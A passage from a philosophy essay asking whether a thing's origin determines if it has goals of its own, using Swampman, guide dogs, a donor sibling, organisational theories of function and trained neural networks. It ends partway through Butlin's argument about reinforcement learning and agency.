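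Berkich replies that people often form intentions without self-consciousness. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger doesn't think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. Berkich prefers Davidson's account. On that account, someone acts with an intention if a favourable attitude toward some result and a belief about how to achieve it cause the action in the right way. Berkich argues that the belief need not involve self-consciousness.

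Berkich also argues that Baker understood programming too narrowly. She treated a machine like a toy car that follows a fixed route set by the notches on a plastic disk. A machine with sensors is more like a car that cuts new notches when it meets an obstacle. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and worked out their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and says that further argument would be needed to show that computers can have beliefs and desires.

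The rovers got information that their programmers never gave them, contrary to Baker's claim that a machine has only what its programmer supplies. But a machine's goals can be its own even if they don't come from its own discoveries. Mission control chose each rover's destination, and that alone doesn't show that the rover wasn't trying to get there. Baker later argued that artifacts don't have a lesser kind of existence than natural objects just because people make them for a purpose, and she expected the line between the two to become increasingly hard to draw.

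## An accidental duplicate of a person: purposes without any history

People doubted the goals of the guardian robot, R2D3 and the Mars rovers because they all had makers. We can also test the role of history by considering something with no relevant past. If a certain kind of past is part of what it is to have a purpose, such a thing should have no purposes, however much it acts as if it did.

In 1987 Davidson imagined an accidental duplicate of himself. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and the tree becomes an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody notices anything odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that no god or machine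 copied Davidson, so the likeness is a coincidence.

Davidson drew a conclusion about Swampman's mind, not its organs. He argued that the copy can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and can't remember his house. It didn't learn the word "house" in a way that would give the word meaning, and Davidson didn't see how it could mean anything or have any thoughts. But he added in a footnote that he wasn't saying an accidental or artificial thing could never think, only that Swampman needs time to build up a history of dealings with the world.

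Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. In *On Swampkinds*, her contribution to a 1996 exchange about Swampman in *Mind & Language*, she explains that Davidson was concerned with the copy's lack of a personal past, while she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary one. Living for a while would give the copy a personal past but not ancestors.

### The copy's heart

Suppose a blood clot gives a man a heart attack, and at that moment an exact copy of him appears. Both clutch their chests. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses this case to explain that, on etiological theories, something is wrong with the man but not with the copy. Natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, and the man's heart is failing to do it, whereas nothing in the copy's past makes pumping blood the job of the thing in its chest.

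Millikan accepts this and says the copy's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. On her view, if its brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking is. She even says the copy is neither tall nor short, because those words compare a creature with others of its biological group, and the copy belongs to no group.

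That last claim seems too strong, because the copy could be tall compared with the people around it whether or not it was human. Similarly, a doctor who found the man and his copy side by side would know what both needed, since both would die if their blood stopped moving. Millikan can reply that this shows only what keeps the copy alive, not what its heart is for.

Dretske gave a similar example about a machine, the "Twin Tercel", which Kelly (2014) describes in *Saving Swampman's Mind* as a car that mysteriously appears in a scrapyard. Even if the needle of its fuel gauge goes up and down with the petrol in the tank, Dretske would say that it doesn't represent the level, because nobody designed it to. On this view the gauge lacks a function because it had no designer, whereas the argument from origin treats having a designer as a reason to deny a machine purposes of its own.

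On other theories, the copy's heart can have a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nanay's view that a trait's function is, roughly, whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so the heart would have the function of pumping blood from the start. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also bases functions on the past, but he includes a thing's past contributions to its own survival. On a theory like his, the heart could get its function after keeping the copy alive for a while. If Tugby is right that things perform functions by contributing to a system's goals, whether the heart performs one depends on whether the copy has any goals.

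### Reaching for a glass

Suppose the lightning copies a thirsty man, and a glass of water is on a table beside the copy. The copy stretches out its arm. According to the system-property theory, it already has the goal of getting the glass. If someone slides the glass to the left, the copy's hand will follow, and if someone puts a box in the way, the copy will reach around it.

On Searle's view, the copy also seems to have a goal, because whatever in the man's brain makes him consciously thirsty is in the copy's brain too. Millikan would say that the copy's arm is moving but the movement has no purpose.

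Wright's theory is harder to apply. As well as his formula for functions, he gave an analysis of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour B is directed at goal G if:

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The copy's movement meets the first condition, since reaching for a glass is a good way to get a drink. Whether it meets the second depends on how we understand "because".

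When we say the copy reaches for a glass in order to drink, we might mean that its brain is now organised to produce whatever movement would get it a drink. The copy meets this condition as soon as it exists. If the glass were glued to the table, the copy would tug at it for a while, then give up and look for a tap. A thermostat does worse by this standard, because its contact keeps closing in a cold room even after someone has unplugged the heater.

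Or we might require the behaviour to occur because of something it has already achieved. At first, nothing the copy has done has brought it closer to a drink. But if its hand starts out too far to the right, the copy sees this and moves the hand left, and it keeps moving left because the gap is closing. By the middle of its first reach, the movement is continuing partly because of what it has already achieved.

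Lalor defends a similar view about thoughts. In his example, a man is about to wave away a fly when a copy of him appears and starts to wave too. The copy will soon stop if there is no fly nearby, but if there is one, it will follow the fly with its eyes and mutter about it. Lalor argues that by then the states controlling its behaviour are about the fly. He requires that some causal process has matched the creature's abilities to its surroundings. Natural selection does this over generations and learning does it within a lifetime, and Lalor sees no reason why it couldn't happen within a single act.

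A stricter reading would require the behaviour to come, directly or through learning, from abilities that natural selection favoured, so the copy would never meet Wright's second condition. Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander hold a similar view about learning. They think that only an evolutionary past can determine what our basic perceptual abilities are for, and that learning can't begin without such a past. In Neander's phrase, the copy can only "replica-learn".

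This is hard to accept for the rest of the copy's life. Suppose the copy takes evening classes in Portuguese. It makes mistakes, the teacher corrects them, and after two years it can order lunch in Lisbon. So can a woman who took the same classes. On the strict view, she has learned Portuguese and the copy hasn't, even though they can now have a conversation in it with each other.

### Thinking about water

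The glass is right in front of Swampman, but Swampman also seems to think about things in general, such as water. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. People there call it "water", and they mean their own liquid because they learned the word from it. Swampman didn't learn the word from either liquid. So if it seems to think "I want some water" a second after it appears, it is unclear why this would be a thought about water rather than the liquid on Twin Earth.

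Millikan objects to appealing to Swampman's disposition to respond to water in the right ways, because we have no good way to decide which of its possible responses count. We can't count only what it actually does, because it makes mistakes. It might see Davidson's sister-in-law in the garden, take her for Davidson's wife and never find out. But if we include what it would do in other situations, we need to know which ones. On Twin Earth it would call a different liquid "water", and at a magicians' convention it might get many things wrong.

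If we count only Swampman's responses in normal conditions, we have to say which conditions are normal for it, and it has no species and no past. Millikan concludes that only history can determine what a thought refers to.

This is a strong argument, but it may show only that Swampman's thought doesn't distinguish between the two liquids. Before chemists discovered that jade is two different minerals, people who wanted jade didn't have either one in particular in mind, but they still wanted something. The argument also has less force against the copy's reaching for the glass, because that particular glass is affecting its eyes and guiding its hand. A creature might be trying to get the thing in front of it before having any definite thought about what kind of thing that is.

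Consciousness makes it even harder to deny that the copy has thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that a creature's conscious experience at a given moment depends only on its body at that moment. If so, the copy has the same experiences as the man. If it has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to the copy that something is red, and that is a state about something.

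Dretske answered that conscious experience does depend on more than the present body. Neander and Papineau argued instead that a creature could be conscious without any states that are really about anything. If they are right, the copy could feel everything a thirsty man feels, including the dry mouth and the discomfort, and still not want a drink. This is possible, but it seems much stranger than the claim that the copy's heart has no function.

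### Swampcows, sharks and the value of the example

Philosophers disagree about whether we should trust our reactions to such a strange case, but many take it seriously. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who were sympathetic to theories that explain what mental states are about in terms of functions, but who hadn't accepted them. Their main reason was Swampman. In the 1996 exchange, Louise Antony took the copy's side in "Equal Rights for Swamp-Persons", while others defended their theories against the Swampman case.

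Millikan defended her view by arguing that Swampman and human beings don't belong to the same kind. She calls a group a "real kind" if its members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about the rest by studying a few. Samples of gold are alike because of their inner structure. Frogs are alike because each generation copies its genes from the last and natural selection removes most harmful changes, so a student can learn about frogs by dissecting one.

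Davidson belongs to one real kind with other humans and to another with Swampman. We could learn by studying Swampman that Davidson spoke French with an accent, which we couldn't learn by studying other people. But Swampman has no human ancestors. Millikan thinks beliefs and desires are historical kinds, like species, so in her view Swampman has no beliefs or desires.

Millikan considers the objection that we can still learn about Swampman from other people. Humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably did, and so Swampman probably does too. She agrees, but says this follows only by logic, because we have stipulated that Swampman is like Davidson. No process that a science could study connects Swampman with humans in general.

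Even if Millikan is right that Swampman isn't human, it could still want things, unless wanting also depends on ancestry. Her *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* argues more generally that the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots must be separate sciences. But researchers in a separate science of robots could still discover that robots have goals.

Neander compared Swampman to a swampcow, an accidental copy of a cow. Most people would probably call it a cow, but biologists define species by descent, and Neander thought philosophers shouldn't overrule them. If our first reaction to the swampcow is wrong, our first reaction to Swampman could be wrong too. She argued that we might make this mistake because, in nature, anything so intricately organised has come from a process such as natural selection, so we assume that Swampman's parts have functions.

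This is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't tell us whether having a goal depends on history, as being a cow does, or only on a thing's present state, as weighing 600 kg does. If a dog chases the swampcow across a field, we can agree that the swampcow isn't a cow and still ask whether it is trying to get away.

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, argues that Swampman is no objection at all to his theory. He treats the theory as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H₂O, not as an analysis of what people mean by their words. Millikan and Neander also make the comparison with water, saying that Swampman could exist but couldn't have thoughts, just as there couldn't be water without H₂O.

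According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau grants that Swampman might have thoughts. He says only that in the actual world, all states that are about things are products of selection. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that if Swampman could have such states without selection, then selection can't be what they consist in.

Papineau's reply would not help someone who denies goals to machines because of their origin. If an accidental copy could have purposes, selection is only how purposes have arisen so far, and they might arise in another way. Machines are also real, so we can't dismiss them as imaginary.

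Dennett didn't think questions about such cases deserved an answer. He asked whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were atom-for-atom like one, and said that a biologist would take this for a laboured joke. Similarly, magnets attract iron and have a certain internal structure. If physicists found something with that structure that didn't attract iron, they would have more important questions to answer than whether to call it a magnet.

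Swampman may not be physically possible. Millikan reports that, according to biologists, large molecules like haemoglobin can't form just from their parts colliding. She jokingly suggests that Davidson's decay could run in reverse and build a copy out of the swamp, but then the copy would also run backwards and remember the movements it was about to make.

Someone who says that a machine lacks goals *because* people designed it is claiming that its origin affects whether it has goals. We can use the duplicate test to examine that claim, even if nobody will ever meet a duplicate. Dennett may still be right that scientists don't need to decide what to call Swampman.

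### New cells and evolving crystals

Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, uses a more realistic example. Biologists are trying to build simple living cells from non-living molecules. In 2016 one team reported that it had most of the necessary parts but not yet an effective way for the DNA to copy itself. Nguyen calls the first complete cell Eve. Part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and without it Eve would die. Eve has no ancestors, but Nguyen thinks this part clearly has the function of running Eve's metabolism.

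Nguyen argues that the part has this function regardless of what Eve's makers intended. In Nguyen's example, Alice, an expert at building these cells, hits her head and starts to confuse the part that runs the metabolism with the part that stores information. She still knows how to put a cell together, so she builds Steve, an exact duplicate of Eve. She intends Steve's metabolic part to store information, but it keeps Steve alive by running the metabolism. Nguyen concludes that running the metabolism is the part's biological function in both Steve and Eve.

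An etiological theorist can insist that neither cell has biological functions yet, since natural selection hasn't acted on either. But if Nguyen is right, even something people built from scratch can have functions its makers didn't give it.

The philosopher Mark Bedau raised the opposite problem, that selection might occur without producing any functions. In one imagined version of his example, clay crystals grow in streams on a lifeless planet. When a crystal breaks, its pieces start new crystals with the same flaws. Some flaws make the clay stickier, so the current is less likely to wash it away before it has grown and broken up. After many generations, most of the clay is sticky because stickiness helped earlier crystals last and spread.

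If the right history of selection were enough for a function, being sticky would now have one. Bedau thought that nothing in such a world has a function, and Nguyen agrees. An etiological theorist could answer that only parts of living things have functions. (Nguyen notes that Bedau later defended a very controversial view of life on which crystals count as alive.) Under this restriction, having a function, like being sunburnt, depends on what a thing is like now as well as on its past.

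A theorist could also accept that the stickiness has a function, but this wouldn't give the crystals goals. If the current changes direction, they don't do anything to stay in place, and they wash away unless they are already stuck firmly enough.

### Which origins could give a machine goals?

Anyone who says that a machine has no goals because of its origin should be able to say which origin would have given it some. The possible answers also have consequences for the accidental copy:

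| What having goals requires | A designed machine | An accidental copy of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors that natural selection shaped | Has no goals | Never has goals |
| Either natural selection or a designer | Could have goals | Has no goals, at least at first |
| Past dealings with the world | Could have goals after a while | Could have goals after a while |
| An origin that nobody planned | Has no goals of its own | Could have goals at once |
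| No particular origin | Could have goals | Could have goals at once |

Someone who thinks a thing needs ancestors to have goals can deny goals to machines, whether or not they had a designer. But they must also deny goals to an accidental duplicate of a person, even after it has lived among people for 40 years.

Many people want to say that the copy has goals and the machine doesn't. They can point to a present difference, such as consciousness, but that isn't an argument from origin. To argue from origin alone, they need something like the exclusion premise, on which a goal can't be a thing's own if someone else planned it. But suppose a laboratory admits that it aimed the lightning because it wanted another philosopher who would drink water and write articles. The premise then implies that the thirsty copy had no goal of its own when it reached for the glass, although its brain and hand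 did exactly what they would have done if the lightning had been an accident.

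## A guide dog and a child conceived as a donor: living things made for others' aims

People bring living things into existence to serve a plan, as the imaginary laboratory that aimed the lightning did. Guide-dog schools breed puppies for a job, and in 2000 a Colorado couple had a son whose tissue matched that of his sick sister.

The Seeing Eye, a guide-dog school in New Jersey, breeds its own dogs. Its *Stage 3* (2024) explains that the school prefers "biddable" dogs, which enjoy working with people, to clever ones. A puppy spends a year in a volunteer's home and then about four months with an instructor, who trains it through consistency, repetition and praise. It learns to leave room for a person's height and width when it passes an obstacle, and to ignore its instinct to sniff.

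Breeders also try to reduce the sniffing. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 traits that guide-dog organisations score from 1 to 5 before training starts, including how easily scents and other dogs distract a dog. The heritability of these traits, the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences, was between 0.08 and 0.21. If the heritability is 0.2 and the parents score one point above average, their puppies should score about 0.2 points above average. Breeding therefore changes such traits slowly, and many dogs never suit the work. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 990 dogs at an Israeli centre, of which 314 became guide dogs or breeding dogs.

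The schools go to this trouble because dogs have their own aims. For example, dogs want to sniff, so an instructor has to teach them not to.

The school planned for its dogs to enjoy working with people and chose their parents accordingly, but when one of these dogs enjoys a morning's work, the enjoyment is still the dog's own. So the fact that the school planned the guiding, while nobody planned the sniffing, doesn't show that only the sniffing is the dog's own aim.

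A guide dog will also refuse some orders. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward", but if a car is turning into the crossing, the dog should stay put. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* calls this "intelligent disobedience". The school taught the dog to do this, so the dog isn't rebelling against the school. But the handler isn't operating the dog the way someone on a ship operates an underwater vehicle.

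We can't infer exactly what the dog wants from the school's purpose. The school wants the handler to be safe. The dog may want that too, or it may only want to avoid cars or earn praise. We could learn more by stopping the praise and seeing whether the dog still steers its handler around low branches that wouldn't touch the dog.

### The Nash family

Molly Nash had Fanconi anemia, a genetic disease that stops the body from making enough blood cells. Her best hope was a transplant of blood-forming cells from a healthy brother or sister with matching tissue, but she had no such sibling. Her parents used in vitro fertilisation and asked doctors to test the embryos.

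Both parents carried one faulty copy of a gene, and a child needs two faulty copies to have the disease. Each embryo therefore had a 3/4 chance of being free of it. Each also had a 1/4 chance of matching Molly's tissue, so the chance of both was

3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 ≈ 19%

*Preimplantation diagnosis for Fanconi anemia combined with HLA matching* (2001) reports that doctors tested 30 embryos and found 24 without the disease. Five of those 24 were HLA matches, close to the expected 5.6, and one of the five became Adam Nash.

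*Successful hematopoietic stem cell transplantation for Fanconi anemia* (2004) reports that doctors gave Molly blood from her brother's umbilical cord 28 days after his birth, and that she was well two and a half years later. The Associated Press's *Test-tube embryo chosen to provide transplant* (2000) called the case the first known of its kind.

According to the Star Tribune's *'Little Frankenstein,' conceived so Minnesota doctors could save sister* (2017), Adam's parents conceived him specifically so that doctors could collect the cells. But his mother, Lisa Nash, told Newsday that they had him "first and foremost because we wanted a bigger family".

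By 2017 Adam had a driver's licence and was helping disabled children to ski. Even if his parents had wanted nothing but the cord blood, their plan would explain why he existed, but the wish to help those children would still be his own. Many people exist because their parents hoped for an heir or another worker on the farm, and they want things for themselves too.

The Nashes did less to shape their son than the school does to shape a dog. Like the film director who hired tall guards, they chose an embryo that already had the feature they needed, and nobody altered its genes. Their plan also didn't depend on what Adam wanted, because the transplant used his cord blood, which hospitals usually throw away. When he was seven, his mother said he would describe it as giving Molly his blood so she would feel better. He may well have had that aim by then, but he can't have had it at the time of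 the transplant, when he was 28 days old.

### What the two cases refute

Guide dogs exist to serve other people's ends, and so did Adam, if we suppose that his parents wanted only the cord blood. Yet both have ends of their own. So we can't conclude that a machine has no ends of its own just because it exists to serve someone else's.

The cases don't show that any machine has ends. A machine might lack them because it isn't alive, can't feel anything, or is too simple.

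The two cases also don't settle whether a narrower rule is true, that a goal isn't a thing's own if everything else about the thing came from its makers too. The school started with animals that already wanted things, and the Nashes relied on the ordinary development of a human embryo, so neither had to work out how to make something that could want.

### Aristotle's inner source of change

If origin doesn't separate a guide dog from a watch, an internal source of change might. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire each have within them a source of change and of staying unchanged. For example, a puppy grows, and a cut on its paw heals. Aristotle says that a bed or a coat, as a product of craft, "has no innate tendency to change".

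Aristotle repeats an example from an earlier thinker, Antiphon. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, the shoot would grow into wood, not another bed. The carpenter gave the wood its shape, but not its power to grow. Similarly, we could say that the school made the dog a guide dog, but that as a dog it has its own source of change.

But a watch also seems to have an inner source of change, since a wound spring keeps the hands moving with nobody touching them. Inner powers are also very common. Koons, who defends Aristotle's view, thinks that even an electron's power to repel other electrons is directed toward a result. If so, a watch contains a great many things with purposes, and we still need to explain why a dog has purposes as a whole and a watch doesn't.

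Aristotle's account of origins raises another difficulty. He thought that a father's semen gave his offspring the form that directed their growth, but he also believed that some shellfish formed out of warm, wet earth, with no parents to give them a form. Babcock and McShea use this in their case against his whole division between natural things and artifacts, since they think that outside fields direct both. A less drastic conclusion is that an inner source of change need not come from a parent. If an oyster had formed in the mud, it would still have built its own shell.

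### Kant's watch and tree

Immanuel Kant made the contrast more precise in 1790, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, by looking at what the parts of a thing do for one another. In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel makes another. A watch also doesn't replace a missing wheel, repair itself, or produce more watches.

A tree produces other trees, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into more of itself. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so losing them repeatedly would kill it. Kant called such a thing an "organised and self-organising being", a phrase that supporters of a modern theory often quote, according to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*.

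A tree can meet this standard even if people planned it. Apple growers usually graft a cutting from the variety they want onto the roots of another tree. A nurseryman chooses both parts and binds them together in order to sell apples. The tree still grows its own leaves, which feed the roots.

Kant thought that we can't make sense of living things without judging them to have purposes. This is a claim about us, and he didn't claim to have discovered that trees really have purposes. The German naturalist J. F. Blumenbach and his followers were less cautious. *On nature and normativity* (Moss and Nicholson, 2012) summarizes the historian John Zammito's research on how they took purposiveness to be a fact about organisms that they could establish by studying them.

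### Keeping oneself in existence

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, also treat purposes as facts about organisms. Their organisational account starts from systems that last only while they are active. A dog's heart pumps blood, and some of that blood feeds the heart. If the heart stops, the dog dies and the heart decays, so the heart is there partly because of what it does. They call this "closure", meaning that a system's activity is one of the conditions for the system's existence.

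On this account, the goals of such a system are the states in which it can go on existing. This also gives the system a standard to meet, because it has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist. Parts have functions under three conditions:

- The part helps to maintain the organisation of the whole system.
- That organisation produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces various parts, which help to maintain it in different ways.

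In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) apply the idea to purpose in general. They argue that a living thing determines itself, because the effects of its activity help determine the conditions it needs to exist, and that its purposes are therefore intrinsic.

A watch fails this test. Its ticking slowly wears out the spring and wheels rather than producing or mending them, so a watch lasts longer in a drawer. A thermostat fails too. It may hold a room at 20 °C for years, but the room's warmth doesn't make or mend the thermostat's metal strip. Mossio and colleagues say that a state isn't a system's goal just because the system corrects departures from it. So they would deny that the thermostat has a goal of its own, but their reason would not be that someone designed it.

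A guide dog passes the test, whatever its breeders intended, because its heart, lungs and gut keep it alive and it keeps them alive. The cells in Molly's transplant also came from someone else's plan. *"Designer baby" cures sister* (Dobson, 2000) reported that tests after 21 days showed the donor cells had taken hold in her bone marrow. Since then her body has kept them alive, and they have made the blood that keeps her alive. Making Molly's blood now seems to be their function in her body, even though they came from her brother.

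The second condition refers to the past because it requires the organisation to have *produced* the part. If lightning accidentally created a copy of a dog, the lightning, not the copy's body, would have produced its heart. On a strict reading, that heart would have no function until the body had rebuilt some of it. But Mossio and colleagues say that functions rest on a system's current organisation, so they might accept that maintaining the heart is enough. Even on the strict reading, a part's function depends on what the body has done for it, not on what anybody intended.

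### Candle flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also keeps itself going. It stays hot enough to burn, turns wax into vapour and sets up a current that draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. A hurricane takes its energy from warm seawater, and its winds speed up the evaporation that feeds it.

Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes have closure, but deny that their parts have functions. They argue that everything in a flame contributes to a single pattern, so we can't distinguish the different ways its parts help. In a living cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, and DNA serves as a template for the cell's proteins.

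A candle flame may also have such a division of labour. It melts the wax that feeds the wick, and it creates an air current that supplies oxygen. These look like two different contributions, but whether we count one or two may depend on how closely we describe the flame, which is awkward for a theory meant to find functions in the system itself.

A bigger problem is that if closure is enough for having goals, then a flame has the goal of staying alight, even though it does nothing when the wax is running out. Similarly, a hurricane that drifts over land and begins to weaken doesn't turn back toward the sea, whereas a hungry dog goes to look for food.

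Mossio and Bich (2014) say it remains controversial whether systems as simple as these determine themselves. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) argues that the account had concentrated too narrowly on how living things produce themselves, and should look instead at how they control their own processes and behaviour to stay alive. This change would probably exclude flames. It would also bring the account closer to the system-property theory, because a thing that controls its behaviour has to respond when something goes wrong.

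### Purposes that don't serve survival

A dog that jumps into a pond after a ball certainly wants the ball, even though chasing it doesn't help the dog stay alive. A prisoner on hunger strike may die, but her aim is still her own. If a thing's own purposes were only those that keep it in existence, we would have to deny some of the clearest purposes we know of.

Reproduction is another difficulty for the account, since many salmon die soon after they spawn. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to functions that cross generations by counting parents and offspring as one organisation that outlasts them both. This may resolve the salmon case, but it doesn't resolve the case of the hunger striker, who may have no children or may not be starving for their sake.

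A supporter of the organisational account could instead distinguish what makes something able to have purposes from what those purposes are. Perhaps a dog can have purposes only because it keeps itself alive, but those purposes can be about anything, including balls. Drawing a related distinction, Nahas thinks that the account concentrates on how purposive beings are physically possible, and so takes too narrow a view of what they can pursue. In Nahas's view, an organism pursues a whole way of life through many activities.

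This seems to be the better version of the account, but it no longer lets us identify a system's goals as whatever the system needs in order to exist. We need some other way to find out that the dog is after the ball, and the obvious one is to watch how it swims around obstacles. But a homing torpedo also changes course to reach its target, so we might then ask why it must be able to repair its own fins before it can have a goal.

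### A machine that repairs itself

Dennett's guardian robot already finds its own energy. Suppose it also replaces its worn joints from a store of spares. It then helps to keep itself in existence, and its parts help in different ways. But a factory made the spares, so the robot maintains its parts without producing them.

Suppose the spares run out and the robot learns to mine and smelt ore and make new joints and circuits, along with the tools for making them. It would seem to meet all three conditions. Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work, but their conditions don't exclude a thing because people designed it. By those conditions, this robot would have purposes of its own.

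Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely outside biology. They may be right, since even a simple cell rebuilds itself far more thoroughly than any ordinary machine. But their judgement is about what non-living things are likely to achieve, so it would apply equally to a robot that had come together by accident.

The robot doesn't depend on its own activity in the way a dog does. A dog that stops breathing dies within minutes, whereas we could switch the robot off, leave it in a shed for ten years and start it again. But some living things are more like the robot. Many seeds can lie dry and almost inactive for years and then sprout.

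On the original version of the account, the robot's goal is its own continued existence, so guarding the sleeper doesn't count as its own purpose. This is so even though the robot makes new joints in order to guard the sleeper, and might drive into a flood and destroy itself to push the capsule onto dry land. By the same reasoning, guiding wouldn't count as the dog's own purpose, except when it helps to keep the dog alive. On the version that lets owners have purposes of any kind, guarding could be the robot's own purpose and guiding could be the dog's.

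### Does a purpose belong to whoever gains from it?

A guide dog's work mainly benefits the handler, but this doesn't show that the purpose isn't the dog's own, as people sometimes claim. A gambler may want one more spin of the wheel even though only the casino can expect to gain from it.

Other properties can also belong to one person and benefit another. Adam's tissue type was his own, but it benefited Molly. John Wagner, the doctor who suggested the procedure to the Nashes, told the Star Tribune that they were choosing an embryo for a trait "of no benefit to the child being born".

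Some philosophers give benefit a more careful role. In *What Functions Explain* (2001), Peter McLaughlin argued, roughly, that a part has a function only if it does some good for a system that has interests, and that organisms have interests because they continually rebuild themselves. Bedau argued in 1992 that theories like Wright's leave out value, because something happens for the sake of an end only if the end is in some way good. This explains his verdict on the clay crystals, since stickiness helps them last but lasting does them no good.

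Both views suggest that whose purpose it is depends on whether things can go well or badly for the thing itself, rather than on who gains from the purpose. Food is good for the dog, whereas oil helps a watch run for the benefit of the person who wears it. This difference lies in what dogs and watches are like now, whether or not anyone planned them.

It is harder to say what makes something good for a thing. Helping the thing to stay in existence doesn't seem to be enough, since few people will believe that more wax is good for a candle flame, and another month of life may do nothing for an old dog in constant pain. These examples suggest that what matters is how life feels to the dog. If so, nothing would be good for a machine that had no feelings, even if it rebuilt itself perfectly.

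Others think that a thing can have a good without feeling anything. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, examines the claim that all living things, including plants, have a good of their own because they have ends. One difficulty is that if having ends is enough, some machines may have a good too. Holm considers whether the organisational account could help. Anyone who derives a thing's good from its ends can't also use benefit to decide which things have ends. If drought is bad for a tree only because the tree has ends, we must know that it has ends before we can say that drought is bad for it.

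## A trained neural network: goals produced by a training process

Unlike the guide-dog school, engineers who train a neural network start with something that doesn't already want anything. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next, and they usually start out random. Engineers choose the layout and a training signal, which scores how well the network is doing. A procedure then adjusts the weights little by little to improve the score, without anyone writing the rules that the network ends up following.

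The network had no likes or dislikes before training, but its makers didn't write its behaviour. This makes it a good test of the narrower exclusion premise, that a goal isn't a thing's own if everything else about the thing also came from its makers.

### Two kinds of training

In supervised learning, the training data include the right answers. A network called AlexNet learned this way to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each image, it gave every category a probability. The training procedure compared these probabilities with the correct label and changed the weights slightly, so that the right category would get a higher probability next time. The network's answer had no effect on which image came next.

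In reinforcement learning, the network gets a score instead of the right answers, and its actions affect the inputs it gets next. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the game score. A good move may not earn any points immediately, so the training procedure has to credit later rewards to the moves that led to them.

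Suppose a player can either take a token worth 2 points, which ends the round, or pull a lever that earns nothing but opens a door to a coin worth 10. DQN's method keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates an error:

*R* + *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action there, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. In this example, *γ* is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the system corrects half of each error.

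- In round one, the system happens to pull the lever and take the coin. The error for taking the coin is 10, so that estimate rises to 5.
- In round two, the error for pulling the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25.

The lever now has a higher estimate than the token can ever have, although pulling it has never earned a point. The system will choose the lever because of what it leads to.

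### Dretske on learning

When a visitor presses a doorbell, the bell rings. Dretske called the press the triggering cause, which explains why the bell rings now. The press rings a bell rather than turning on a light because an electrician wired it that way. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, which explains why the system responds to the trigger as it does. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can also be a structuring cause, and that it gives a system reasons of its own.

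Butlin illustrates the view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. It meets three conditions:

- Some internal state of the bird goes with a feature of its surroundings, in this case red pellets.
- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

The sight of a pellet triggers the peck, but the bird is disposed to peck because pecking at such things has been rewarded before. A thermostat's strip bends when the room is cold, but it controls the heater because an engineer wanted it to. So Dretske can say that the bird has its own reason for pecking, while the reason for the thermostat's behavior was the engineer's.

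This gives the argument from origin some support in the case of the thermostat, but Dretske's theory denies the thermostat agency because it never learned anything, not because an engineer designed it. The theory also denies agency to the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, and no engineer designed that.

Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, plants and simple gadgets would count as agents, but admits that there is more to say. The reply won't persuade supporters of the system-property theory, who already think that thermostats have goals.

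In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because a thing can't be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed learning in networks. A trained network seems to be both artificial and a product of learning. Its makers gave it the ability to learn, as evolution did for birds, but they didn't set each connection themselves.

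### Butlin's argument that reinforcement learning produces agents

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. In outline, his argument runs:

1. Agents have goals, so we can judge what they do by whether it serves those goals.
2. After training, some pattern of activity in AlexNet goes with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", because it goes with pandas. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions.
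3. But AlexNet isn't an agent. It has the function of sorting images and pursues nothing.
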